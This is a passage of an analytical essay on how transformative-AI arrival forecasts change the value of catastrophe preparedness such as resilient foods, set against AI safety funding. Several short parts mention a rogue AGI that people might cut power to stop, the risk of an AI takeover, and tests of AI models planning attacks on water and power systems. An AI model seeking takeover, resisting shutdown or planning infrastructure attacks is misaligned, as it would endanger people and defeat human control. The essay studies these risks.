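| Forecast | Useful years of a 20-year plan | Useful years of a 75-year plan | Cost per life, 20-year plan |
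|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 20 | 75 | $100 |
| Expert panel | 17 | 38 | $120 |
| Erdil | 12 | 21 | $160 |
| 70% by the end of 2030 | 6.1 | 9.7 | $330 |
| 50% before 2028 | 3.2 | 3.2 | $630 |

Under the most aggressive forecast, the plan costs about six times as much per life saved as it would without AI. That difference is large, but smaller than the tenfold range in published estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war. The expert panel's forecast hardly affects the 20-year plan but halves the value of the 75-year plan. Even if AI came twice as fast as the panel expects, the 20-year plan would keep about 14 useful years.

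In the last row, the assumed arrival rate after 2027 affects the result more than the published range for arrival before 2028. Raising the chance of arrival before 2028 from 35% to 65% lowers the useful years from 4.0 to 2.4, while lowering the rate after 2027 from 20% to 5% a year raises them from 3.2 to 6.9. Forecasters and their critics argue mostly about the next year or two, but an analyst of preparedness also needs to know what they would expect if transformative AI didn't arrive by then.

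A lag between the forecast event and the end of the need for preparedness also matters most when arrival is early. A five-year lag raises the number of useful years in the last row from 3.2 to 8.1, which lowers the cost from $630 to about $250 per life. For the expert panel, the same lag adds less than a year and a half.

A donor who gives weight to several forecasts should average the useful years, not the arrival dates or the costs. With equal weight on the expert panel and the most aggressive forecast, the 20-year plan has ten expected useful years and costs $200 per life. Averaging the two costs per life gives $375, which is too high because it ignores that most of the lives saved are in the slower scenario.

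Mowshowitz warns against overconfidence about when transformative AI will arrive. In this view, a plan for AI is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later.

### Horizons that already allow for AI

Adding an arrival rate for AI to a horizon already shortened because of AI counts the same possibility twice. It is unclear how far this applies to Denkenberger's 20-year horizon, since AI may explain much of that figure or none of it. Denkenberger gave AI as one reason for the figure, but it goes back to the 2016 estimate of how long plans and research stay useful.

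Suppose a plan would last 40 years on average without AI, and an analyst shortened this to 20 to allow for AI. The 5% lapse rate then consists of 2.5% for the plan's own decay and 2.5% for AI. If the analyst now gives AI a 10% chance of arriving each year, that figure should replace the old 2.5%. The chance of use is then 0.5/13, or 3.8%, and the cost is $260 per life. Adding the 10% to the full 5% counts AI twice and gives $310.

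At this arrival rate, leaving AI out by mistake is worse than counting it twice. If the 20-year horizon didn't allow for AI but an analyst assumed that it did, the analyst would report $110 per life instead of $310. Double counting could at most raise the reported cost from $210 to $310, and only if the plan would have lasted forever without AI. At an arrival rate of 2%, double counting can be the worse mistake, because the deduction for AI already included in the horizon may be larger than the one the analyst wants to make.

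Double-counting can be avoided when the original discount rate has a published breakdown. In 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell used a rate of 4%, including 1.4 percentage points for major changes that might stop the expected benefits from appearing. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* subtracts those 1.4 points from its own 3.8% for AI and rounds the remaining 2.4 up to 3, on the grounds that most of the 1.4 was probably for other dangers. Adding 3 points to GiveWell's rate gives 7%, which would have cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%. With the later of its two forecasts, the essay uses a rate of 5%, which would have cut it by 19%.

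An analyst comparing food plans with AI safety should use the same AGI arrival dates for both. Denkenberger and colleagues count existential risk from AI over the next 100 years, partly because they treat an investment in AI safety as funding a researcher's whole career, at an average cost of $6 million. If AGI arrives in five years, a food plan loses its later benefits, but most of the researcher's career would also come too late to make AGI safer. An analyst who shortens the horizon for food should therefore count only the safety research that people could finish before AGI arrives.

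## Would preparations still be needed once transformative AI is near or here?

The calculations so far assume that a plan becomes worthless as soon as transformative AI arrives. That would be right if AI killed everyone, or if it had already given people better protection. If neither happens, people still need the plan. Let k be the probability that AI's arrival leaves the plan as useful as before. Then

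chance of use = p / (p + w + a) + a / (p + w + a) × k × p / (p + w)

The part before the plus sign is the earlier formula. The rest is the chance that AI arrives first, the plan stays useful, and the catastrophe then comes before the plan lapses. For the $100 million preparation, with an annual risk of 0.5%, a lapse rate of 5% and an arrival rate of 10%, the results are:

| Probability that the plan stays useful | Chance of use | Cost per life |
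|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | $310 |
| 20% | 4.4% | $230 |
| 50% | 6.2% | $160 |
| 100% | 9.1% | $110 |

### If AI destroys humanity

In most surveys, the estimated probability of extinction from AI is too low to explain a large deduction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Growiec and Prettner report that AI accounts for about three percentage points of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 in forecasts on the platform Metaculus.

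If AI's arrival ended humanity in 16% of cases and otherwise left the plan just as useful, the cost per life would rise only from $110 to about $120. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of about 50%, which would raise the cost only to $160, and they were probably more worried than most people. Anyone who uses the full $310 must therefore either consider extinction nearly certain or expect AI to protect people from nuclear winter soon after it arrives.

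### If AI supplies better protection

AI replaces a food plan only if someone builds what it designs and the food reaches the people who would otherwise starve. The American power grid illustrates the gap between finding a weakness and fixing it. Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weak points and model how critical systems depend on each other (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). OpenAI has also offered power companies its cyber defences. But *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that utilities may not be free to spend much on technology, because regulators limit which costs they can recover from customers.

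Physical protection takes time to put in place. Denkenberger and colleagues note that replacing a large custom-built transformer can take months or years, and that storing years' worth of food would take many years and worsen malnutrition in the meantime. AI could speed up the design of a factory that makes sugar from plant fibre, but the factory would still need materials, builders and an owner willing to pay for capacity that may never be used.

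These delays would shrink if AI also transformed construction. At the 30% annual growth that Growiec and Prettner consider, the economy would double in less than three years, and protection that looks expensive today could become cheap. But governments would still have to choose to buy it, and they have neglected cheap preparations before.

Access to protection built with AI would probably be unequal too. Many of the people a food plan could save live in poor countries that import food, and these countries may be the last to get that protection. If AI soon protected 60% of the people the plan would have saved, and the other 40% still depended on the plan, it would cost about $180 per life saved.

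### How much would the annual risk have to rise?

AI may also make catastrophes more likely before it makes them less harmful. In an online discussion in 2026, Denkenberger argued that the annual risk of nuclear war had grown since about 2021, because of the war in Ukraine and because AI might destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Denkenberger also thought AI's growing capabilities had raised the annual risk of an engineered pandemic. If AGI ended both risks, though, preparations would matter for fewer years. Given these changes and the growth in spending on AI safety, Denkenberger doubted that preparedness had become much more or less cost-effective relative to AI safety.

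The first two changes can cancel exactly. Suppose that the annual risk triples from 0.5% to 1.5% while an arrival rate of 10% is added, and that the plan is worthless once AI arrives. The chance of use is then

0.015 / (0.015 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.165 = 9.1%

which is the same as before. In general, the annual risk has to rise by a factor of 1 + a/w to offset the arrival rate, whatever its starting level. Plans that would otherwise last longest need the largest increase:

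| Average life of the plan | 2% arrival rate | 10% arrival rate | 20% arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 years | 1.4 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 75 years | 2.5 times | 8.5 times | 16 times |

Finishing preparations quickly can become more important even when the chance of using them stays the same. If the plan takes two years to finish, it loses 1% of its value at the original risk with no AI, but 21% when the risk has tripled and AI has a 10% yearly chance of arriving. The chance of use also depends on when the risk increases. If the risk stays at 0.5% for three years before tripling, the chance of use is 6.9% instead of 9.1%.

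### Has AI raised the risk of a pandemic?

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct estimates. In the study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

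Taken literally, these answers mean that the risk had already risen fivefold, more than enough to offset a 10% arrival rate for a 20-year plan. A later survey by the same institute makes that hard to believe. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had matched virologists on the test. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two surveys had different panels, but forecasters may react less to an actual test result than they expect to beforehand.

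The second survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use language models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. After the results came out, the median risk estimate fell to 0.2%.

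Forecasters also considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and for that case they gave a risk of 0.7%. Here is what the different figures would mean for a pandemic plan with a 5% lapse rate and a 10% arrival rate:

| Assumption | Annual risk | Chance of use |
|---|---|---|
| After the trial results | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| AI helps half of non-experts make influenza, with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.6% |
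| AI makes novices five times as successful | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 9.1% |

Without AI, an annual risk of 0.3% would give the plan a 5.7% chance of being used, so only the last row offsets the shorter horizon. The safeguards in the second row are protections against misuse of AI models and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA sellers screen customers and orders. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25% without these safeguards. Good prevention would therefore remove much of the extra need for preparedness.

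The trial is only limited reassurance. It used models from the summer of 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, and it tested novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. The surveys are also limited, because an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is much smaller than the pandemics that many global plans are meant for, and AI may not raise both risks by the same proportion.

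### Has AI raised the risk of nuclear war?

There seem to be no comparable numbers for AI's effect on nuclear risk. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, provide a baseline. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

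Their survey also gives a sense of how large a threefold increase would be. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. New technology could weaken deterrence by making ballistic missile submarines easier to detect, but that scenario didn't change the median forecast. To offset a 10% arrival rate for a 20-year plan, AI would therefore have to raise nuclear risk about as much as fighting between Russia and NATO would.

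The arguments that AI raises the risk of nuclear war are mostly about crises. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) says that AI-enabled warfare will leave commanders less time to think, and that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information.

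One recent incident came close to this pattern. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounting a CNN story). An interception might not have led to war, let alone nuclear war, and a single close call doesn't show how often such errors will happen.

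In the model of false alarms by Barrett and colleagues, crises account for about half of the total risk. As a rough estimate, if AI doubled the danger in a crisis but changed nothing at other times, the annual risk would rise from 0.5% to 0.75%. To triple the total risk through crises alone, AI would have to make them five times as dangerous.

AI could also lower the risk of nuclear war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that AI analysts could examine millions of ways a conflict might escalate or end, while people still made the decisions. That would help most before a crisis, when staff have time to question the results.

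Nuclear risk has probably grown for reasons that have little to do with AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. An analyst should raise the estimate of annual risk to reflect such changes whether or not AI is coming soon.

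### Preparing for harm that AI could cause

Some preparations would help against AI or people who misuse it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggests that such harm could come soon. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $10 million per life, $100 billion equals only 10,000 deaths, so analysts shouldn't treat these percentages as the risk of a million deaths.

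A long loss of electricity is a more specific danger. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Three of them produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. The researchers gave the models information about possible targets and didn't have them carry out the attacks, so we can't tell from the results how likely a continent-wide blackout is. The acting head of the American cybersecurity agency nevertheless calls major disruptions inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

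The 2021 study by Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the value of preparing for such a loss, including one caused by coordinated cyberattacks. (A preprint by Denkenberger and colleagues also lists a computer virus that uses narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task.) The study compares its package of radios, tested instructions and government plans with research on AGI safety, at the point where the world has already spent $3 billion on that research. These are the average inputs for a global loss of industry, and the main results:

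| | Poll-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of future value lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% |
| Cost of the package | $30 million | $50 million |
| Chance that the first dollars beat AGI safety | over 99% | 99% |
| Chance that the last dollars beat AGI safety | 88% | 50% |

The models give very similar values for the first dollars spent, although their estimates of how much of the loss the package would avert differ by a factor of 13. This similarity depends largely on the assumption that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. In Sandberg's model, that assumption makes the first dollars about 70 times as valuable as the average dollar. Denkenberger has since accepted that such first-dollar results are out of date, because donors have spent more on the work.

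The models differ more in their averages than in these probabilities. In the poll-based model, the package as a whole is on average 100 times as cost-effective as AGI safety. In Sandberg's model, it is on average only 0.2 times as cost-effective, yet has a 76% chance of being the better choice, because a few very favourable outcomes dominate the average for AGI safety. The poll is weak evidence because the respondents were people at a 2018 conference who had just heard a presentation on the subject, and they chose from broad ranges, the highest of which ran from 10% to 100%.

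AI could lower this estimate by shortening the horizon or raise it by increasing the annual risk. If it cut the horizon in the poll-based model from 25 years to six, the package's average advantage would fall from 100 times to 24 times, without accounting for AI safety research also having less time to pay off. If AI also tripled the annual risk, the advantage would be 72 times. Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no numerical estimate of the risk of a coordinated cyberattack, so even the starting risk is largely a judgement.

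Preparations for life without electricity are harder for AI to replace than most other plans, because data centres and networks would fail with the grid, while unplugged radios and printed instructions would still work. Denkenberger and colleagues also mention that people might shut down electricity on purpose to stop a rogue AGI. A tested way to feed people without industry would make a shutdown less deadly, and so more credible as a last resort. None of this would help much against an AI that could kill the survivors and intended to.

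### Could a catastrophe change how AI turns out?

A catastrophe before AI arrives could also affect the long-term future by changing who builds AI and what they want from it. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe might leave people with worse values, which AGI could then make permanent. For instance, a war might bring to power governments that care more about military advantage than safety, or destroy the trust countries need to agree on limits on AI.

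Denkenberger has pointed out that this route applies mainly if a nuclear war doesn't destroy civilisation. If industry collapsed, nobody could make advanced chips or run large data centres, and AGI would come much later. By then, as the 2021 study notes, the bad values might have faded. The delay could also give people more time to learn how to make AI safe, although in a poorer and more divided world they might not use that time well.

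Either of these effects could easily be the larger. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well, a war that lowered this to 76% would reduce the future's expected value by a twentieth, while a delay that raised it to 84% would add a twentieth. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish the two cases. History has examples of both, since the Second World War was followed by the United Nations and by a nuclear arms race. Fear of a disaster may be enough to improve cooperation. Perry World House reports that concern about AI has already led to modest progress in reducing nuclear risks outside traditional arms control.

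If transformative AI arrives sooner, a catastrophe is less likely to come first, but one that does may be more influential. With a 0.5% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance that it comes before AI is 20% if AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, and 4.8% if AI has a 10% chance. If a war came first and didn't change those chances, AI would follow after an average of 50 years at 2% and ten years at 10%, so institutions would have less time to recover at the higher rate.

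These effects matter only to estimates that count future generations. An analyst who includes the harm from worse values should also include the possible benefit of delay, even though doing so may reduce the estimated long-term value of a plan that keeps industry running. The lives the plan saves during the catastrophe count in full either way.

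## How do horizons change what is worth funding?

A preparation can be well worth its cost and still be a worse use of money than an alternative. The time horizon affects which option is better most when the options pay off over different lengths of time. For example, the most detailed comparison of resilient foods with AI safety includes a century of risk from AI but, in one of its models, about 20 years of benefits from food.

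### Resilient foods and AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compare the two by how much of humanity's long-term future each dollar preserves. Their estimate of the risk from AGI combines two figures. The first is about a quarter of an assumed 16% total existential risk over the next century, and the second is a direct estimate of 8% for AGI alone, which gets a third of the weight. They assume that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling this work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. They also assume that an extra researcher costs $6 million over a career and draws others into the field. With the average values of these inputs, one career preserves about 0.001% of the future's value.

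The comparison is with an extra dollar for AI safety once the world has already spent $3 billion on it. For the 100 millionth dollar that goes to food, Denkenberger and colleagues report 84% confidence in the survey model that food is the better use of the money, and 93% in Sandberg's model. Here are those results beside the ones for earlier dollars, with the ratio of food's average cost-effectiveness to that of AI safety:

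| Money for food | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| First dollars | 400 times, 98% confidence | 100 times, 99% |
| Average dollar | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 3 times, 93% |

(The paper's text gives the last ratio as 3, and one of its tables gives 4.)

The confidence levels are probably more reliable than the ratios, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying the survey model's average inputs makes the average dollar spent on food more than 200 times as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety, but the published ratio is 20. This is probably because the simulation divides by the number of safety researchers, which it draws from a bell curve wide enough to include values near zero. A few such draws greatly raise the average estimate for AI safety but hardly change how often food is more cost-effective.

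Denkenberger and colleagues think the longer horizon for AI puts food at a disadvantage, but how much depends on when AI arrives. If the risk from AI were spread evenly over the century, counting only the first 20 years would remove four fifths of it and raise the survey model's ratio for the last dollars from 6 to 30. If AI instead had a 10% chance of arriving each year, about 86% of the risk would fall within the first 20 years, and the ratio would rise only to about 7.

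At the same rate, a food plan also keeps about 35% of its value if its average life is 20 years, and 15% if it is 75. If the value of AI safety is left unchanged, the ratio of food's cost-effectiveness to AI safety's for the last dollars spent falls from 6 to about 2 in the survey model and from 3 to less than 0.5 in Sandberg's. AI safety then becomes the better choice in Sandberg's model, where confidence in food had been higher. This calculation somewhat favors AI safety, because research planned for the 2040s would often come too late.

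### Criticisms of the comparison

Three evaluators for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, gave the paper by Denkenberger and colleagues overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the lowest rating, praising the paper's ambition but thinking it too weak a basis for moving money from AI safety to food.

Bates would have compared each option with doing nothing. A direct comparison with AI safety can make food look excellent merely because the model of AI safety is pessimistic. If doubling all safety work averted 30% of the bad outcomes instead of 3%, the survey model's ratio of food's cost-effectiveness to AI safety's for the last dollars would fall from 6 to 0.6, with no change in the estimate for food.

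Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they wanted to attract money to food and had not meant to take it from AI safety. As an outside benchmark, they offered an estimate that the last dollar from the funder Open Philanthropy reduces existential risk at a cost of $200 trillion per world saved. They put food at a median of about 10,000 times as cost-effective. (Their own figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future per dollar implies $5 billion per world, or 40,000 times as cost-effective.) Open Philanthropy was looking for such opportunities, so an advantage that large suggests that the food model is too optimistic.

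The cost estimate is probably too low. Bates found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm of a full-scale nuclear war. The model includes no cost for spreading the knowledge or supplying raw materials, and it assumes that distribution networks survive. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the figure was likely too low and said they had since raised it. If the same protection cost ten times as much, the average advantage in the survey model would fall from 20 to 2, the same drop as from shortening the horizon from 20 years to two.

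Bates also objected that the paper discounts neither costs nor benefits, and wrote that most economics editors would reject a projection this long if it did not test discount rates. The authors called this valuable future work. Discounting might well make food look better relative to AI. At 3%, the 20 years of food benefits count as 15 years, a loss of a quarter, while a century of evenly spread AI risk counts as 32 years, a loss of two thirds. The ratio of 6 would therefore rise to about 14. This advantage disappears if most of the AI risk comes soon, and discounting would make both options look worse compared with spending that helps people now.

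Denkenberger and colleagues called their result robust because, for the first dollars spent, it reversed only when several inputs were unfavourable at once (three in the survey model and five in Sandberg's). Bates replied that those unfavourable values might not be unfavourable enough. One of Sandberg's five was a horizon of 30 years, the low end of his range. Someone who expects AI within ten years would consider that too long.

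An outside estimate puts the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods much closer to that of AI safety. In Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, written in 2022, Marie Buhl estimated that pilot projects for resilient foods would reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for about $260 million. Buhl called this estimate extremely rough, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, and noted that ALLFED's estimates were about 100 times more optimistic. The 2022 paper's median for AI safety works out to about $250 million for the same reduction.

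Buhl's estimate also uses a long horizon, applying the benefit of the pilots to nuclear risk for the rest of the century, about 78 years. If the pilots stayed useful for only 20 years and the risk were constant, the cost would be about $1 billion. That would fail the $500 million standard Buhl's team was using, which the original estimate passes.

In a 2026 discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, which presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the lives their donations save, Denkenberger wrote that food's value relative to AI safety has changed little, partly because Denkenberger now expects AI safety to receive far more than $3 billion. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, as the paper assumes, spending $9 billion on AI safety would cut the value of the next dollar to a third of what it would be at $3 billion. A 10% yearly chance of AI reduces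 the value of a 20-year food plan by about the same proportion.

Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That total includes global health and animal welfare, so it doesn't show how much will go to AI safety. It is also unclear whether the value of an extra AI safety dollar has fallen. The ranking website puts the cost of a 0.01-point reduction in existential risk through AI safety at about $120 million, half the median in the 2022 paper. Denkenberger thinks the two figures agree well. Language models did much of the research behind the website's estimates, so those estimates are weak evidence either way.

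Denkenberger accepts that outside analyses have rated food preparedness closer to AI safety in cost-effectiveness than the papers did. When the two are close, the time horizon can decide the comparison, because a threefold change in how many years the work stays useful is enough to put either one ahead.

### Fast and slow preparations

Donors to preparedness also have to choose between measures that are ready soon and measures that last. Suppose one preparation is ready in a year and works for five, and another takes eight years to finish and then works for 50. Without AI, the slow one provides ten times as many useful years. If AI arrives at a constant yearly rate a and makes both useless, a preparation that takes L years to finish and then lasts D years has

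e^(−aL) × (1 − e^(−aD)) / a

expected useful years:

| Yearly arrival rate of AI | Ready in 1 year, works for 5 | Ready in 8 years, works for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 50 |
| 2% | 4.7 | 27 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 12 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.0 |

At a discount rate of 10%, the slow preparation is still slightly better than the fast one if both cost the same, but it is worse if it costs more than about 1.25 times as much. The fast one provides more useful years at rates above about 12%.

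When AI may come soon, finishing a preparation early adds much more value than making it last longer. At the 10% rate, completing the slow preparation in four years instead of eight raises its expected useful years from 4.5 to 6.7, while making it last 100 years instead of 50 adds almost nothing.

A donor who is unsure about the arrival rate should give the slow preparation more credit than it would get at the average rate. If 2% and 20% are equally likely, the fast preparation has an average of 3.6 useful years and the slow one has 14, because the slow one has so many useful years if AI turns out to be far away. At the average rate of 11%, the two are nearly tied.

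Some of the cheapest work on resilient foods can also be done quickly. Denkenberger and colleagues would first prepare to reach national leaders through the media in a catastrophe, so that the leaders at least know which foods their countries could produce. Denkenberger says ALLFED now concentrates on pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions, that cost far less than those in Buhl's estimate. Buhl thought greenhouses, seaweed and leaf protein were the best candidates for pilots, partly because they need little advanced technology.

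Delay also affects the choice between research and advocacy. CEARCH recommends policy campaigns over further research and development on the margin. It estimates that a campaign is 30 times as cost-effective as the GiveWell benchmark and a pilot study 14 times. Suppose that the study takes a little over two years and then works for 17, and that the campaign succeeds only at the end of its five years and then works for 25. At a 10% arrival rate for AI, the study falls to about 6 times the benchmark and the campaign to about 7, so most of the campaign's lead disappears. If the campaign succeeded halfway through the five years, it would be at about 9 times the benchmark.

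ALLFED objected that policy work depends on research, and that governments could do harm by acting on a poorly understood problem. CEARCH's author agreed that policy in this area would probably rely on ALLFED's research for years. But if a two-year study has to come before a five-year campaign, then at the 10% rate there is a 50% chance that AI arrives before any policy changes. Short timelines therefore favour both campaigns that can use existing research and new studies whose results officials could use straight away.

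### The break-even period

A donor doesn't need an exact horizon to make a decision. It is often enough to know the break-even period, the number of years a preparation must stay effective to match a chosen alternative use of the money. If the benefit is the same every year,

break-even period = assumed period of effectiveness / ratio to the alternative

The $100 million preparation saves 50,000 expected lives a year. Denkenberger estimates that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, so the same money would save about 20,000 lives if given to them. The preparation matches that in about five months.

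CEARCH estimated that its pilot study was 14 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity over 17 years, so the study needs about 1.2 effective years to break even with the charity. Vasco Grilo, who proposed the lower probability of nuclear winter, got a ratio of 2.5, which raises this to 6.8 years. The study would also take a little over two years to complete, so on CEARCH's figures a donation would break even about three and a half years after it was made, and on Grilo's after about nine years.

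The same division works for the other estimates:

| Preparation | Alternative | Assumed years | Ratio | Break-even period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEARCH's policy campaign | GiveWell charity | 25 | 30 | 0.8 years |
| CEARCH's pilot study | GiveWell charity | 17 | 14 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with Grilo's probability | GiveWell charity | 17 | 2.5 | 6.8 years |
| Last dollars for food, survey model | AI safety | 20 | 6 | 3.3 years |
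| Last dollars for food, Sandberg's model | AI safety | 75 | 3 | 25 years |
| Rethink Priorities' food pilots | $500 million per 0.01 points of existential risk | 78 | 1.9 | 41 years |

Sandberg's model gave 93% confidence in food and the survey model gave 84%, but Sandberg's result requires a horizon more than seven times as long. His model's confidence is higher mainly because its inputs have narrower ranges. The percentages alone would probably mislead a reader about which result holds over a short horizon. Both rows also depend on the unstable ratios, so the exact numbers of years aren't very reliable.

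If AI might arrive first, the break-even period should be compared with the expected number of useful years. At a 10% arrival rate, the pilot study has about 6.6 expected useful years, which is more than five times its break-even period on CEARCH's figures and about equal to it on Grilo's.

A donor who asked only whether AI will probably arrive before the break-even date would be misled in the same way as one who relied on a median arrival date. If there were a 60% chance that AI arrives on the day the study ends and a 40% chance that the study has its full 17 useful years, it would most likely achieve nothing. But it would have 6.8 useful years in expectation, enough to match the charity on Grilo's figures.

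The charity a preparation is compared with may have a limited horizon too. A charity that treats sick children this year loses little of its value if AI arrives in 2030, but one whose benefits come through higher adult earnings could lose a lot. A preparation would need fewer useful years to break even with the second charity. If an analyst shortens the horizon only for the preparation, that charity will look better than it should.

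### Should funders act on AI timelines?

Few donors outside AI safety adjust their grants for the possible arrival of AI. Chris Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, thinks this is a mistake (*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, 2026). Conrad gives at least a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI arrives within one to six years, and thinks even a 25% chance within five years would justify looking for grants that do well if it arrives. Conrad compares today to 2023 and 2024, when global health and climate donors mostly failed to plan for a Trump victory, which had about a 50% chance, and then lost much of the government spending they relied on.

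The simplest adjustment is to move money from programmes with slow benefits to programmes with fast ones. A donor who knew that AI would arrive in a year, and that no present programme would matter afterwards, should prefer pain relief today to schooling that raises incomes in the 2040s. Nobody knows this, but the same reasoning supports moving some of the money as early arrival becomes more likely.

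Conrad also suggests asking what would still hold a field back if AI made research much faster. For meat grown from cells, that might be regulation, which would make work on regulation more valuable relative to laboratory research. Resilient foods would still need things AI can't supply by inventing a better process, such as trade agreements that hold in a famine or a government's decision to pay for idle factories. This supports CEARCH's preference for policy work, provided the campaigns succeed quickly.

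A commenter called Dicentra found it odd to accept such short timelines without considering a move to a field closer to making AI go well. Conrad agreed, and said the advice was for people who had already decided to stay. Grantmakers know their own fields, and an AI organisation might do better to hire someone with years of experience in AI. Conrad also admitted that staying might be a form of denial.

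The objection is stronger for donors than for specialists, because a donor can redirect money in a day, while an expert on seaweed farming would take years to become useful in AI safety. Whether the donor should do so depends on how much good the next dollar for AI safety does, which can't be determined from short timelines alone. Another commenter saw less need for such a drastic choice and preferred projects that are valuable whether AI comes early or late. A preparation that breaks even in a year or two fits that description, though it may still do less good than the best work on AI.

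Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether even people who work on AI should concentrate on scenarios in which AI that fully automates AI research arrives early. It considers arrival by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and separates the probability of each scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good an effort would do if that scenario happened. If such AI arrives early, the problem is more neglected and the danger of an AI takeover is greater, but there is less time to build up money, staff and understanding.

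The value of avoiding a takeover also depends on when AI arrives. Forethought's two estimators think a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if their work would reduce takeover risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there as in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now may meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they may have the most leverage if AI arrives closer to 2035. The estimators say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

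The distinction between probability and leverage is useful for preparedness too. Suppose a donor at the end of 2026 assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to Forethought's three AI arrival dates, and that preparations stop mattering when AI arrives. The fast preparation from the earlier table provides no useful years in the first scenario and five in each of the others, for a probability-weighted average of 2.5. The slow one provides none, one and 11, which also averages 2.5.

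Neither preparation helps if AI arrives at the end of 2027, so the donor's choice between them depends only on how likely 2035 is compared with 2045. Raising the probability of arrival in 2027 from 50% to 80% lowers both averages to one year if the other two scenarios keep their relative weights. A high chance of very early arrival is a reason to consider spending the money on something other than preparedness.

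Late scenarios may also involve more danger for preparations to guard against. Forethought's estimators put the chance that a war, an engineered pandemic or a similar catastrophe spoils the long-term future at 1.5–3% if AI arrives in 2027 and 4.5–5% if it arrives in 2045. (These figures are another sign that the survey model puts the long-term losses too high.)

### What an estimate should state

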